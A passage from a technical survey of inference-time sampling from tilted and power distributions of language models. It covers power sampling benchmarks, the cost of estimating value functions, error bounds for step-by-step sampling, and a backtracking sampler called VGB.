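| String | Base policy | Power distribution | Low-temperature sampling |
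|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ab | 0.444 | 0.561 | 0.390 |
| ba | 0.278 | 0.219 | 0.305 |
| bb | 0.278 | 0.219 | 0.305 |

Low-temperature sampling makes the most likely string, ab, less likely than it was under the base policy. It favours b as the first letter because strings starting with b have a total probability of 0.556, but that probability is split between two strings that are each less likely than ab. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, show that the total variation distance between the two methods can be arbitrarily close to 1 even for two tokens.

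The missing factor is a value function. As Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, derive, the next-token probabilities of the power distribution are proportional to

π_ref(y_h | y_{1:h−1})^α · ζ(y_{1:h}),

where ζ(y_{1:h}) is the average of π_ref(completion | y_{1:h})^{α−1} over completions from the base policy. V* is ζ times π_ref(y_{1:h})^{α−1}, which the algorithm already knows. In the two-letter example, ζ is 1 after a and 1/2 after b, enough to reverse the preference for b.

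Ji and colleagues illustrate the effect on reasoning with a toy model that answers "what is 2 + 2?" The model starts by planning 40 percent of the time and by guessing the other 60 percent. It answers correctly 95 percent of the time after planning and 55 percent after guessing, so the base policy is right 71 percent of the time overall. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling plans only 16 percent of the time and is right 74 percent of the time, compared with 55 and 86 percent for the power distribution.

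### What power sampling achieves

Karan and Du sample from the power distribution approximately, using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Each step picks a random position in the current response y and redraws everything from there at low temperature. The new response y′ replaces y with probability

min(1, π_ref(y′)^α · q(y | y′)/(π_ref(y)^α · q(y′ | y))),

where q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ from y. The unknown normalising constant cancels. The output converges to the power distribution as the number of steps grows, but for long responses convergence can take exponentially many steps. Karan and Du therefore build the response in blocks of 192 tokens and run 10 steps after adding each block.

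The experiments used α = 4 and compared the method with GRPO, trained on problems from the MATH benchmark. MATH500 has 500 test problems from MATH, HumanEval has 164 programming tasks, and the GPQA subset has 198 graduate-level science questions. The table gives the percentage solved on the first attempt.

| Model and benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
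| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
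| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling beats GRPO or comes within about four points of it in every row, without training or a verifier. Its largest margin, on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is weak evidence for power sampling because that GRPO run left the model worse than it started. Low-temperature sampling accounts for more than 60 percent of the improvement over the base model in eight of the nine rows. Power sampling adds 1.5 to 15 points to the low-temperature score.

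Power sampling's advantage over GRPO is clearer when the model gets several attempts at each problem. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling solved more problems than GRPO when given two or more attempts, and with many attempts it solved as many as the base model.

Power sampling generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500, where its responses averaged 679 tokens. Under Karan and Du's formula, this multiplier is proportional to response length, so it would be about 40 at their limit of 3,072 tokens. Ji and colleagues warn that, without an external reward, power sampling can strengthen a base model's harmful tendencies as well as its mathematical ability.

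### Faster power samplers

Several papers from 2026 reduce the computation this takes. Ji and colleagues generate from left to right and estimate ζ directly. At each step, they sample eight completions (rollouts) from the base policy for each of the eight most likely candidates and average the weights. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this solved 75.8 percent of problems in 0.22 minutes each, compared with 74.8 percent in 2.5 minutes for Metropolis–Hastings. The simpler method of taking a majority vote over 16 ordinary responses solved 78.9 percent, but it scored slightly lower than Ji and colleagues' sampler on HumanEval and GPQA.

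*Power-SMC* (2026) runs many partial responses in parallel and reports being up to 17.6 times as fast as Metropolis–Hastings. It also proves that, among methods that draw the next token without looking ahead, only sampling at temperature 1/α removes the variance that each step adds to the correction weights. Low-temperature sampling therefore gives good proposals for the power distribution, provided that a later step corrects them.

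In Metropolis–Hastings, redrawing from a random position tends to change only details, because most tokens in a proof or a program follow from a few earlier decisions. Zhou and colleagues keep the method but favour positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured by entropy, has just jumped. On MATH500, redrawing 16 times from positions with large jumps gave distinct final answers 63 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for positions with small jumps.

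They also analyse an idealised model in which responses form a symmetric tree with k real decisions on every path. Their sampler needs on the order of k steps to get close to the target, whereas choosing positions at random takes on the order of H steps if the first decision comes within a few tokens. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, use entropy in a similar way and report speed-ups of up to 12.6 times. Their method had the best or joint-best accuracy in five of nine settings.

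Zhou and colleagues also compared the samplers directly. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Karan and Du's sampler solved 73.1 percent of problems, and the three newer ones solved between 78.2 and 79.0 percent. On the harder 2026 AIME mathematics competition, ordinary sampling solved 4.8 percent, low-temperature sampling 6.4 percent and the best power sampler 13.1 percent, more than double either of the others. But power sampling still depends on the base model giving correct solutions a relatively high probability.

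### Why exact values can be out of reach

Computing V* exactly means averaging over every completion, and the number of completions grows exponentially with the remaining length. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* why there may be no shortcut, even when the target itself is easy to sample.

Their examples use a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptography depends on such functions existing. A program can easily produce the pair (f(X), X) by choosing a random X and then computing f(X). A generator that writes from left to right and remembers only what it has written must write f(X) first, then invert f to find a matching input. An earlier example, a number followed by its prime factors, has the same structure.

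This carries over directly to V*. Let the base policy be uniform over pairs (z, x) of n-bit strings, let f be a one-to-one one-way function, and let the tilt be 1 if z = f(x) and 0 otherwise. The tilt is easy to check, and C_act is only 2. Given exact values, the step-by-step sampler could start from any z and find the matching x in about 2n draws. An efficient way to compute V* would therefore make f easy to invert. The hard part is computing the values, since the sampler needs very few value queries.

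Building on earlier work in cryptography, Arnon and colleagues also state exactly which distributions an efficient left-to-right sampler can produce. Their samplers use a separate circuit for each step, and each circuit receives the whole output so far and fresh randomness. The next-block pseudoentropy of a string is the total entropy that its tokens, each given the preceding ones, appear to have under any efficient test. An efficient sampler with small KL error exists if and only if this quantity is close to the string's true entropy.

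A pseudorandom generator shows how large the gap can be. Suppose it stretches a secret 128-bit seed into 256 bits that no efficient test can distinguish from uniformly random bits. The output has at most 128 bits of true entropy but appears to have 256. Without the seed, an efficient left-to-right sampler can do little better than choose each bit uniformly at random, so its KL error is about 128 bits.

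A few bits of hidden memory add little power to a sampler, because a sampler that passes k hidden bits from step to step can be replaced by one without hidden memory that is roughly 2^k times as large. Changing the order of writing can help more. For example, a sampler that can insert tokens anywhere can write the prime factors first and then put their product in front.

The theorem applies to every training method, because it allows the circuits to depend on the target in any way. If one-way functions exist, it rules out a general efficient method for computing V* from the base policy and the reward. It doesn't show that ordinary alignment rewards contain hidden cryptographic problems.

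### Estimating the values

In practice, developers train a network V̂ to approximate V*. Its accuracy has two natural measures. The global value error ε_V is how far V̂ lies from V*, as a ratio, at each prefix. The Bellman error ε_B compares V̂ with itself. The true values satisfy

V*(y_{1:h}) = E_{π_ref}[V*(y_{1:h+1}) | y_{1:h}],

because averaging over the next step and then over the rest is the same as averaging over all completions. The Bellman error is how far V̂ departs from this equation, as a ratio, at each prefix.

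The most direct method is regression on rollouts. A developer draws complete responses from the base policy, computes their tilts, and trains V̂ to predict the final tilt from each prefix by minimizing squared error. The best predictor is the average tilt given the prefix, which is V*. In one experiment, Rohatgi and colleagues sampled responses to 50,000 prompts asking for a Python test case. They cut each response at a random point and trained a small network on the language model's internal activations to predict whether the full response would be valid.

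*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* associates this kind of regression with the global error. The match is loose because squared error measures differences, not ratios. If the true value is 0.0003, a prediction of 0 has a tiny squared error but an infinite ratio error. Imperfect training, a finite sample and a network that cannot represent V* all add to the error.

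Contrastive twist learning (a "twist" is another name for V̂) aims at the distribution over prefixes. For each length h, it considers the distribution proportional to π_ref(y_{1:h}) · V̂(y_{1:h}) and minimises the KL divergence to it from the true prefix distribution π*(y_{1:h}). Writing Ẑ_h for the average of V̂ over base-policy prefixes of length h, this divergence is

E_{π*}[log(V*(y_{1:h})/V̂(y_{1:h}))] + log(Ẑ_h/Z).

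This error is also global, but it averages log ratios over prefixes drawn from the target. It stays the same if all values at one length are multiplied by the same constant, which is harmless because the constant cancels when the sampler chooses the next token. Training raises V̂ on prefixes from the target and lowers it on prefixes from the current approximation. This requires samples from the target before the sampler has learned to produce them, so training has to approximate them with importance sampling or particle methods.

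A related method, SIXO, trains a classifier to distinguish target prefixes from base-policy prefixes. The log-odds of the best classifier are log(V*/Z), so training it also fits V* globally, up to the constant factor Z.

Soft Bellman recursions train V̂ at each prefix to match its own average one step later, and to match the true tilt at the end of the response. They are called soft because, when the equation is written for β log V*, an average of exponentials replaces the usual maximum. These methods control the mismatch at each step, called the Bellman error. They can learn from single steps without complete rollouts, but small errors may accumulate. For example, if the error is 1 percent at each of 100 steps, V̂ can be wrong at the start by a factor of up to 1.01^100, or about 2.7.

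### The cost of rollouts

Without a trained network, an algorithm can estimate V* at a given prefix by averaging the tilts of n rollouts. For a yes-or-no reward that a rollout earns with probability p, the average has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). Setting the standard deviation equal to εp gives

n = (1 − p)/(p · ε²),

or about 1/(p · ε²) when p is small. With 20 steps left in the three-letter problem, p is (2/3)^20, or about 0.0003. An error of 10 percent then takes about 330,000 rollouts, or 6.7 million letters, for a single prefix. After the first letter of a 100-letter string, it takes about 3 · 10^19 rollouts.

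For a general tilt, 1/p − 1 becomes the χ²-divergence between the target's and the base policy's distributions over completions of that prefix. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an exponential tilt at β = 0.1, this is at most about 5,500, so an error of 10 percent takes at most about 550,000 rollouts. By the same formula, the eight rollouts per candidate that Ji and colleagues use may be too few. They give an error of about 35 percent if the χ²-divergence is 1, but with α = 4 the weight is the cube of a completion's probability, which can vary far more than a divergence of 1 implies. Their benchmark accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the output follows the power distribution closely.

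Fresh rollouts are an inefficient way to estimate values when the reward is yes-or-no. From the prefix with 20 letters to go, rejection sampling finds a successful completion after about 3,300 attempts on average, while estimating the value to within 10 percent takes about 100 times as many. Estimating values this way at every step repeats the search that partial scores were meant to avoid.

Learning helps when a network can apply what it learns from some prefixes to many others. In the three-letter problem, V* depends only on the length of the prefix and whether it contains c. A network that has learned this pattern near the end of the string can extend it backwards with a Bellman recursion. Each step averages over just three next letters, so the recursion doesn't need to sample a rare success.

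Other value functions are simple to write down but hard to learn. Rohatgi and colleagues built a task from blocks of bits in which the base policy sets the last bit of each block to 0 if the earlier bits in the block contain an even number of ones, and to 1 otherwise. The reward is 1 if every block ends in 0. After the last bit of a block, the network only has to read that bit to determine whether the block has failed. One position earlier, it has to compute whether the number of ones is even, a type of function that gradient descent is known to learn slowly. With blocks of five bits, the trained networks learned the values at the ends of blocks much sooner than the values one position before, where the sampler's choice determines whether the block will end in 0.

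## How accurate must the scores for partial responses be?

Step-by-step sampling reproduces the tilted distribution when V̂ equals V*. A trained V̂ has errors, and the sampler uses it at all H steps, so errors that look harmless at one step may add up over a response. Suppose first that V̂ has a small global value error ε_V, meaning that

1/(1 + ε_V) ≤ V̂(y_{1:h})/V*(y_{1:h}) ≤ 1 + ε_V

for every prefix. Write π̂ for the distribution of the sampler's output.

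### A small error repeated at every step

Rohatgi and colleagues return to the three-letter problem and make V̂ too high by a factor of 1 + ε_V on every prefix that ends in a, and exact on all others. The error never exceeds this factor, however many a's the prefix contains. But the sampler compares only the candidates for the next letter, and V̂ is always too high for a relative to b. The sampler therefore picks a with probability (1 + ε_V)/(2 + ε_V) instead of 1/2, independently at each position.

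With ε_V = 0.1, this probability is 0.524. The mean number of a's is then about 0.024H too high, while the standard deviation of the number of a's under the target is √H/2. The total variation distance therefore grows roughly in proportion to ε_V · √H until it approaches 1. The distances below come from a normal approximation.

| | H = 100 | H = 1,000 | H = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess a's on average | 2.4 | 24 | 238 |
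| Standard deviation under π* | 5 | 16 | 50 |
| TV(π̂, π*) | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

Every string the sampler returns still avoids c and earns the full reward, so a developer who tracked only the success rate would not notice that the distribution is wrong. Strings with at most H/2 a's make up at least half of the target distribution, but at H = 10,000 the sampler returns each of them at least 85,000 times less often than it should. Rohatgi and colleagues also give a version with an exponential tilt, where the loss of regularised reward grows in proportion to H.

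No V̂ with the same global error can do much worse than this. At each step, the sampler's next-token probabilities are those of π*, multiplied by V̂/V* and rescaled. The logarithm of that multiplier varies by at most 2 · log(1 + ε_V) between tokens. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on exponential averages of bounded quantities, then limits the KL divergence at each step to ½ · (log(1 + ε_V))². Divergences add up over the steps, so

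KL(π̂ ‖ π*) ≤ (H/2) · (log(1 + ε_V))² and TV(π̂, π*) ≤ (√H/2) · log(1 + ε_V).

This bound is tighter than the published one, H · √(2 · log(1 + ε_V)), which exceeds 1 for three or more steps when ε_V = 0.1. By the tighter bound, step-by-step sampling works if ε_V is well below 1/√H. To guarantee a distance of 0.05 over 10,000 steps, V̂ has to be within about 0.1 percent of V* everywhere.

### Scores that arrive one step late

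The other failure that Rohatgi and colleagues construct involves no random-looking perturbation at all. The base policy is uniform over strings of H zeros and ones, the reward is the fraction of ones, and β = 1/H. The tilt is then e raised to the number of ones, and the target writes each digit as 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or 0.731. The estimate is the true value function delayed by one step:

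V̂(y_{1:h}) = V*(y_{1:h−1}).

Since this score does not depend on y_h, it is the same for both candidates for the next digit. The sampler therefore accepts them equally often and samples from the base policy. Its average reward is 0.5 instead of 0.731, and it loses 0.12 of regularised reward at every length. At H = 100 its total variation distance from the target is already about 0.98, although V̂ is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.86.

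V̂ does contain the missing information, but one step late: the score of y_{1:h+1} shows whether y_h was a good choice. An algorithm that could go back and redraw y_h could use this information, but step-by-step sampling can't revise earlier choices. The networks trained on the task with blocks of bits had the same kind of lag at the end of each block.

### Comparing the scores with each other

Instead of the global error, one can bound the Bellman error ε_B, so that V̂ at each unfinished prefix and the average of V̂ one step later are within a factor of 1 + ε_B. Zhu and Lu, in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, assume that V̂ equals the true tilt on finished responses and prove that step-by-step sampling then satisfies

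TV(π̂, π*) ≤ 2H · ε_B.

The proof tracks the distribution over prefixes as they get longer. Let P_h be the distribution proportional to π_ref(y_{1:h}) · V̂(y_{1:h}), so that P_H is the target π*. Let Q_h be the same distribution with V̂(y_{1:h}) replaced by its average over the next token. If the sampler's prefixes of length h followed Q_h, adding one more token would give exactly P_{h+1}. If they follow P_h instead, the error is small, because the weights in P_h and Q_h differ by at most a factor of 1 + ε_B, which puts the two distributions within 2ε_B of each other in total variation. Adding a token to both by the same rule cannot increase this distance, so each step contributes at most 2ε_B to the final error.

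The sampler's distance from the target can grow in proportion to H. Suppose the base policy starts each response with the letter a or b with equal probability, and V̂ gives both letters the same score. After a, the score rises by a factor of 1 + ε_B at each later step, regardless of the rest of the response. After b, it falls by the same factor. The sampler picks each first letter with probability 1/2, and no later step can change that choice. With ε_B = 0.01 and H = 100, the final tilts differ by a factor of about 7. The target therefore puts 88 percent of its probability on responses that start with a, and the sampler's distance from it is 0.38. For small H · ε_B, the distance is close to H · ε_B/2.

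In other problems the bound is far larger than the actual distance. When V̂ is 10 percent too high for prefixes that end in the letter a, the Bellman error is about 0.05 at nearly every prefix. The bound is then uninformative beyond about ten letters, while the actual distance at 100 letters is 0.19. These errors change sign with the latest letter and partly cancel, whereas the errors after the fair coin toss all have the same sign.

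### Why consistent scores do not compound their errors

If the Bellman error is zero, V̂ at any prefix is the average of V̂ over finished responses that start with that prefix. V̂ is then the exact value function for the tilt given by its own scores for finished responses, and step-by-step sampling draws exactly from the distribution with that tilt. The only remaining error is the difference between this tilt and the one that defines π*, and it enters once instead of H times. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the resulting distance from π* does not depend on H. Using Hoeffding's lemma as before shows that this distance is at most ½ · log(1 + ε_V), or 0.048 for an error of 10 percent.

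In the three-letter problem, for example, suppose the tilt gives 10 percent more weight to successful strings whose last letter is a. With the exact values for this tilt, the sampler draws the last letter with slightly wrong probabilities and all the others with the correct ones, so its distance from π* is 0.024 at every length. If V̂ instead overrates every prefix that ends in a, the output is tilted by 1.1 raised to the number of a's, and its distribution is very different from the target.

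One way to get consistent scores is to train a policy π̃ and define the scores from its probabilities:

V̂(y_{1:h}) = V̂(y_{1:h−1}) · π̃(y_h | y_{1:h−1})/π_ref(y_h | y_{1:h−1}).

Rohatgi and colleagues call this an implicit value function. They suggest that its consistency explains why implicit scores guided individual tokens better than explicit ones in earlier experiments. A network trained by regression on rollouts isn't guaranteed to be consistent. But a consistent V̂ can still be inaccurate, because errors in the next-token probabilities of π̃ multiply over the response. Keeping ε_V small may therefore be the harder training problem.

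### Limits that hold for every algorithm

The failures described so far involve only one sampler. A more sophisticated algorithm might do better with the same scores, unless they contain too little usable information.

Without scores for partial responses, the number of evaluations needed depends on sequence-level coverage. Rohatgi and colleagues show that this holds for any algorithm that draws and evaluates complete responses. In their example, the base policy is uniform over the 2^H strings of zeros and ones. A secret random set S, containing a fraction 10/C of the strings, has reward 1, and all other strings have reward 0. With β = 1/log C, the tilt is C on S and 1 elsewhere, so a sample from the target is in S at least 90 percent of the time, and C_seq is at most C. An algorithm that evaluates only C/40 strings finds a member of S with probability at most 1/4. Otherwise, its evaluations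 all return 0, as they would if every string had reward 0 and the target were the base policy. The two targets are at least 0.8 apart, so the algorithm's output distribution cannot be within 1/4 of both. The algorithm therefore needs on the order of C evaluations, and C can be as large as 2^H.

Zhu and Lu ask how much an imperfect V̂ improves this. Their algorithm draws next tokens and queries V̂ at prefixes of its choice, and it may output only a response whose every prefix it has queried. As the discussion of partial scores mentioned, a V̂ that merely changes by at most a factor of L per step leaves a worst-case cost of order L^{2H/3}. If V̂ also has a Bellman error of at most ε_B, their lower bound becomes

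(1 + ε_B)^{2H/3}, up to a constant factor.

It applies to any algorithm that must come within total variation distance 1/3 of the target for every problem in the class.

The construction uses a uniform base policy over strings of length H and a secret prefix u of length d. V̂ is 1 for every prefix up to length d. After that, each step multiplies V̂ by 1 + ε_B if the string began with u and divides it by 1 + ε_B if it did not. A finished string that began with u therefore has a tilt (1 + ε_B)^{2(H−d)} times as large as one that did not. If the number of possible prefixes of length d is no larger than this ratio, strings that begin with u have more than half of the target's probability.

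An algorithm within 1/3 of the target must therefore return a string beginning with u more than 1/6 of the time. All scores up to length d are equal, so the algorithm cannot use them to find u. Scores further along a wrong branch are the same for every other choice of u, so they rule out only that branch. If u is equally likely to be any of the possible beginnings, an algorithm that visits Q of them finds u with probability at most Q divided by the total number of possible beginnings, so Q must be at least a sixth of that total.

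The rule against unqueried outputs simplifies this count because an algorithm must visit u before it can return a string that begins with u. The argument also holds without the rule. An algorithm that had not found u could then guess, but its guess would add only one candidate to the Q it had already tried.

Zhu and Lu set d = 2H/3 and use an alphabet with 1 + ε_B letters, which requires ε_B to be a whole number. Using two letters and a shorter secret repairs the argument for smaller errors and gives at least the stated bound for every ε_B up to 1. For ε_B = 0.05 and H = 1,000, the secret can be 123 letters long, and an algorithm must visit about 2 · 10^36 beginnings. The general formula gives a weaker bound of 10^14, which is still far too many to visit.

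The exponential growth with H disappears when ε_B shrinks in proportion to 1/H. For example, if ε_B = 1/H, (1 + ε_B)^{2H/3} stays below 2. Zhu and Lu show that when ε_B shrinks this way, several algorithms, including ones that extend many partial responses in parallel, need computation that grows only polynomially with H.

### Why a constant global error can still be enough

This lower bound appears to conflict with a result from Rohatgi and colleagues. They prove that an algorithm that can delete tokens as well as add them reaches the target in polynomially many steps for any constant ε_V, provided it can evaluate the true tilt of finished responses. But a V̂ with constant global error usually has constant Bellman error too.

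Converting one error into the other resolves the conflict. If V̂ is within a factor of 1 + ε_V of V* everywhere, then moving from V̂ to V*, averaging over the next step and moving back to V̂ costs that factor twice. So

1 + ε_B ≤ (1 + ε_V)².

In the other direction, the factors of 1 + ε_B can multiply over the remaining steps, so the only general guarantee is

1 + ε_V ≤ (1 + ε_B)^H.

If the global error of V̂ is bounded by a constant, so is its Bellman error, but even with a constant Bellman error, the global error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. At 5 percent per step, V̂ can be wrong by a factor of about 130 over 100 steps and 10^21 over 1,000 steps.

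In the hidden-branch example, V̂ is as inaccurate as this freedom allows. When the secret has 123 letters, V̂ gives u a score of 1, but the true value of u is about 4 · 10^18. This cannot happen in a problem with a constant ε_V, because V̂ would then have to score u well above the alternatives as soon as the algorithm reached it.

The lower bound is for the hardest problems with a given Bellman error, and other problems with the same error can be easy. For example, in the three-letter problem where V̂ overrates prefixes ending in a, the Bellman error stays near 0.05 as H grows, so the lower bound for problems with that error is exponential. But the global error stays at 0.1, and an algorithm that deletes tokens can solve this problem in polynomial time.

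Zhu and Lu say that subexponential complexity is possible only when the Bellman error is small. This is true if nothing else is known about V̂. In their appendix, they prove a polynomial bound under a constant global error and explain that it is compatible with the lower bound, because the lower bound applies when only the Bellman error is known.

The Bellman error is much easier to check than the global error, so the choice between them matters in practice. A developer can compute the Bellman error at a given prefix from the next-token probabilities and one score per candidate, while checking the global error requires rollouts to the end of the response. But small Bellman errors at the checked prefixes are weak evidence about long responses unless they are well below 1/H. In the hidden-branch problem, for example, a check at any single prefix would find an error of no more than 5 percent.

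### Average errors that are not enough

So far, both kinds of error have been measured by their worst case over all prefixes. Training, however, makes errors small only on average over some distribution, so a few prefixes may still have very large ones. Rohatgi and colleagues examine three natural ways to average or measure the error and show that none guarantees useful samples, even when the error is tiny.

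Fitting the value estimate V̂ by regression on rollouts from the base policy suggests measuring its accuracy on average over the base policy's prefixes. The condition is that at each prefix length, V̂/V* and V*/V̂ each average at most 1 + ε_V under π_ref. For a counterexample, let the base policy be uniform over binary strings of even length H. If the first half of a string is all zeros, its tilt is λ = 2^{−H/2}, plus 1 if the second half equals a secret string g. All other strings have tilt 0. The target distribution then returns the string of H/2 zeros followed by g at least half the time.

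Let V̂ be exact up to the middle of the string. After that, it gives the score λ to every prefix whose first half is all zeros and 0 to every other prefix, so it carries no information about g. Near the end of the secret response, V̂ is too low by a factor of nearly 2^{H/2}, but the base policy produces the whole response with probability 2^{−H}. The average error is therefore at most 2^{−H/2}, or 9 · 10^{−16} for H = 100. An algorithm that uses only these scores produces the same outputs for every g, so for some g it returns the secret response with probability at most 2^{−H/2}. With access to the true tilt, it could recognise the secret response, but it would have to search through about 2^{H/2} candidates to find it.

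The cause is a shift between the base policy and the target. The target always starts with H/2 zeros, which the base policy almost never generates, so an average over the base policy's prefixes barely reflects how accurate V̂ is on the prefixes the target generates.

Another natural condition bounds the difference |V̂ − V*| instead of the ratio, but an algorithm may then still need exponentially many queries. Suppose it must find one secret string of H binary digits, which takes H queries with exact values. The true value of a correct prefix of length h is 2^{h−H}, which is at most 2^{−H/2} in the first half of the string. If V̂ is 0 there and exact afterwards, the difference is at most 2^{−H/2} at every prefix, but the algorithm gets no guidance until it has guessed more than half of the digits. With H = 100, it has to find one prefix among 2^51, or about 2 · 10^15. Unlike in the previous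 example, enough queries would find the answer.

This condition bounds the difference at every prefix. Regression on rollouts gives a weaker guarantee, a small average squared difference under the base policy, so a low regression loss does not by itself guarantee that V̂ can guide a sampler.

Part of the trouble is scale. Halving the tilt and all the scores leaves the problem unchanged but halves the additive error. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a bound relative to the difficulty of the prompt does work:

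|V̂(y_{1:h}) − V*(y_{1:h})| ≤ ε_V · Z,

where Z is the average tilt under the base policy. If Z is known, adding ε_V · Z to every score removes all underestimates and raises the average score only slightly, and the adjusted scores meet a condition that is sufficient for sampling. Whether the relative bound is enough when Z is unknown remains open. For yes-or-no rewards, a rough estimate of Z from fresh draws takes about 1/Z of them, which is also the cost of rejection sampling. The adjustment therefore saves computation only if knowledge of Z comes from somewhere cheaper, such as a network trained to predict how hard a prompt is.

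The remaining condition is a small mean squared error in the log-values β · log V̂, which are on the same scale as the reward. Scores that meet this condition can still leave out a large part of the target, as in the following construction. The base policy's first digit is 0 with probability η = 1/H⁴ and 1 otherwise, and its later digits are fair coin tosses. The target's first digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 1, its later digits are also fair coin tosses. After a 0, each later digit matches the corresponding digit of a secret string g with probability 1 − η. The temperature β is small enough to keep the rewards between 0 and 1.

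Now let V̂ be exact after a first digit of 1. After a first digit of 0, let it give every prefix the value that a prefix agreeing with g would have. This value is the same for every g, so V̂ contains no information about g. The error is still small on average under both distributions, because the base policy rarely starts with 0 and the target rarely departs from g after starting with 0. For H = 100, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.0001 under the base policy and 0.001 under the target, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. The target returns the secret response almost half the time, but for some g an algorithm returns it with probability at most 2^{−99}. A similar construction works for the average of any fixed power of the error.

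More queries to V̂ cannot help, because the scores are the same for every g. This construction would fail with access to the true reward, which gives the number of digits that agree with g. Flipping one digit at a time would then find g in about H evaluations. Rohatgi and colleagues expect a lower bound on queries to hold even with access to the true reward, but they don't prove one.

The result shows a difference between scoring finished and unfinished responses. Inference-Time Pessimism has a useful guarantee in terms of the reward model's mean squared error when the base policy covers the comparator well. If a response has only one step, action-level coverage is enough to meet this condition. In the construction with many steps, action-level coverage is only H⁴/2, but the ratios multiply over the steps, so the base policy produces the secret response exponentially less often than the target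 does.

### An average error that is enough

What does suffice is an average of the ratio error over prefixes from the target itself. Rohatgi and colleagues require that, at each length h,

E_{π*}[V*(y_{1:h})/V̂(y_{1:h})] ≤ 1 + ε_V and E_{π*}[V̂(y_{1:h})/V*(y_{1:h})] ≤ 1 + ε_V.

Individual errors can be large if they are rare. If V̂ is too low by a factor of 100 on prefixes that make up 0.1 percent of the target, this adds only 0.1 to the average of V*/V̂. But a large ratio raises the averages in proportion to its size, whereas it barely changes a mean squared error in log-values.

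The average of V*/V̂ limits how badly V̂ underrates prefixes that the target needs. The average of V̂/V* limits how much total score V̂ gives to bad prefixes. Because π*(y_{1:h}) equals π_ref(y_{1:h}) · V*(y_{1:h})/Z, it can be rewritten as

E_{π*}[V̂(y_{1:h})/V*(y_{1:h})] = E_{π_ref}[V̂(y_{1:h})]/Z.

This identity holds when V* is positive everywhere, as it is for an exponential tilt. With yes-or-no rewards, the condition must use the right-hand side, because π* never visits prefixes with V* = 0. If it used the left-hand side, then in the problem with one secret string, setting V̂ = 2^{h−H} for every prefix of length h would satisfy it with ε_V = 0, even though this V̂ contains no information about the string.

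All three counterexamples violate the sufficient condition by a wide margin. The table uses H = 100 and gives the averages over the target at the worst length.

| Condition that is not enough | Size of the error | Average ratio under π* |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratio under the base policy | 9 · 10^{−16} | V*/V̂ averages 6 · 10^14 |
| Difference at every prefix | 9 · 10^{−16} | V*/V̂ is infinite |
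| Root-mean-square error of log-values | 0.001 | V̂/V* averages 3 · 10^29 |

Under the sufficient condition, an algorithm that deletes and redraws tokens has a polynomial cost even if it cannot evaluate the true tilt. The guarantee is weaker than closeness in total variation. For any δ > 0, a response y drawn from the target satisfies

π*(y)/π̂(y) ≤ 48H · (1 + ε_V)²/δ

with probability at least 1 − δ. For H = 100, ε_V = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 58,000. The algorithm may thus return typical target responses much too rarely, but the shortfall grows only linearly with H. In the counterexamples, and for step-by-step sampling with a constant ε_V, it can grow exponentially.

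Together, the two averages also keep the χ²-divergence of the target's prefix distribution from the distribution proportional to π_ref · V̂ below (1 + ε_V)² − 1. Earlier theory for particle methods needed V̂ to be accurate at every prefix. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) instead proves a guarantee for these methods using bounded χ²-divergences between the true and estimated prefix distributions.

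The condition is hard to meet because it concerns prefixes from the target, while training data usually come from the base policy. Contrastive twist learning is the closest match among the usual training methods. The KL divergence it minimises would be about 17 nats, infinite and 68 nats in the three counterexamples with H = 100, so an accurate estimate would expose the bad scores, but the samples used for that estimate would have to include the secret responses. A small KL divergence also does not guarantee a small χ²-divergence, because a few rare prefixes can make the χ²-divergence huge. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open when standard training methods produce scores that satisfy their conditions.

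## Can deleting and redrawing tokens correct inaccurate scores?

Rohatgi and colleagues let the sampler delete tokens as well as add them, so that it can use scores that arrive a token late. They call their algorithm VGB, for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking.

### The rule for moving up and down the tree

The beginnings of all possible responses form a tree. Its root is the empty response, the children of a prefix are the prefixes one token longer, and the leaves are the finished responses. Step-by-step sampling walks down from the root to a leaf. VGB walks both down and up. At the prefix y_{1:h}, it makes one move:

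1. With probability 1/2, stay at y_{1:h}.
2. Otherwise, pick a neighbour at random. The parent has weight V̂(y_{1:h}), and the child that adds the token y_{h+1} has weight π_ref(y_{h+1} | y_{1:h}) · V̂(y_{1:h+1}).

After T moves, the algorithm returns the current node if it is a leaf and starts again if it isn't. Without the pauses, the walk would always be at an even depth after an even number of moves, so its distribution would never converge.

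To find the distribution on which the walk settles, multiply all the weights at y_{1:h} by π_ref(y_{1:h}). This leaves the probabilities of the moves unchanged. The edge between any prefix and its parent now has the same weight from both ends:

f(y_{1:h−1}, y_{1:h}) = π_ref(y_{1:h}) · V̂(y_{1:h}).

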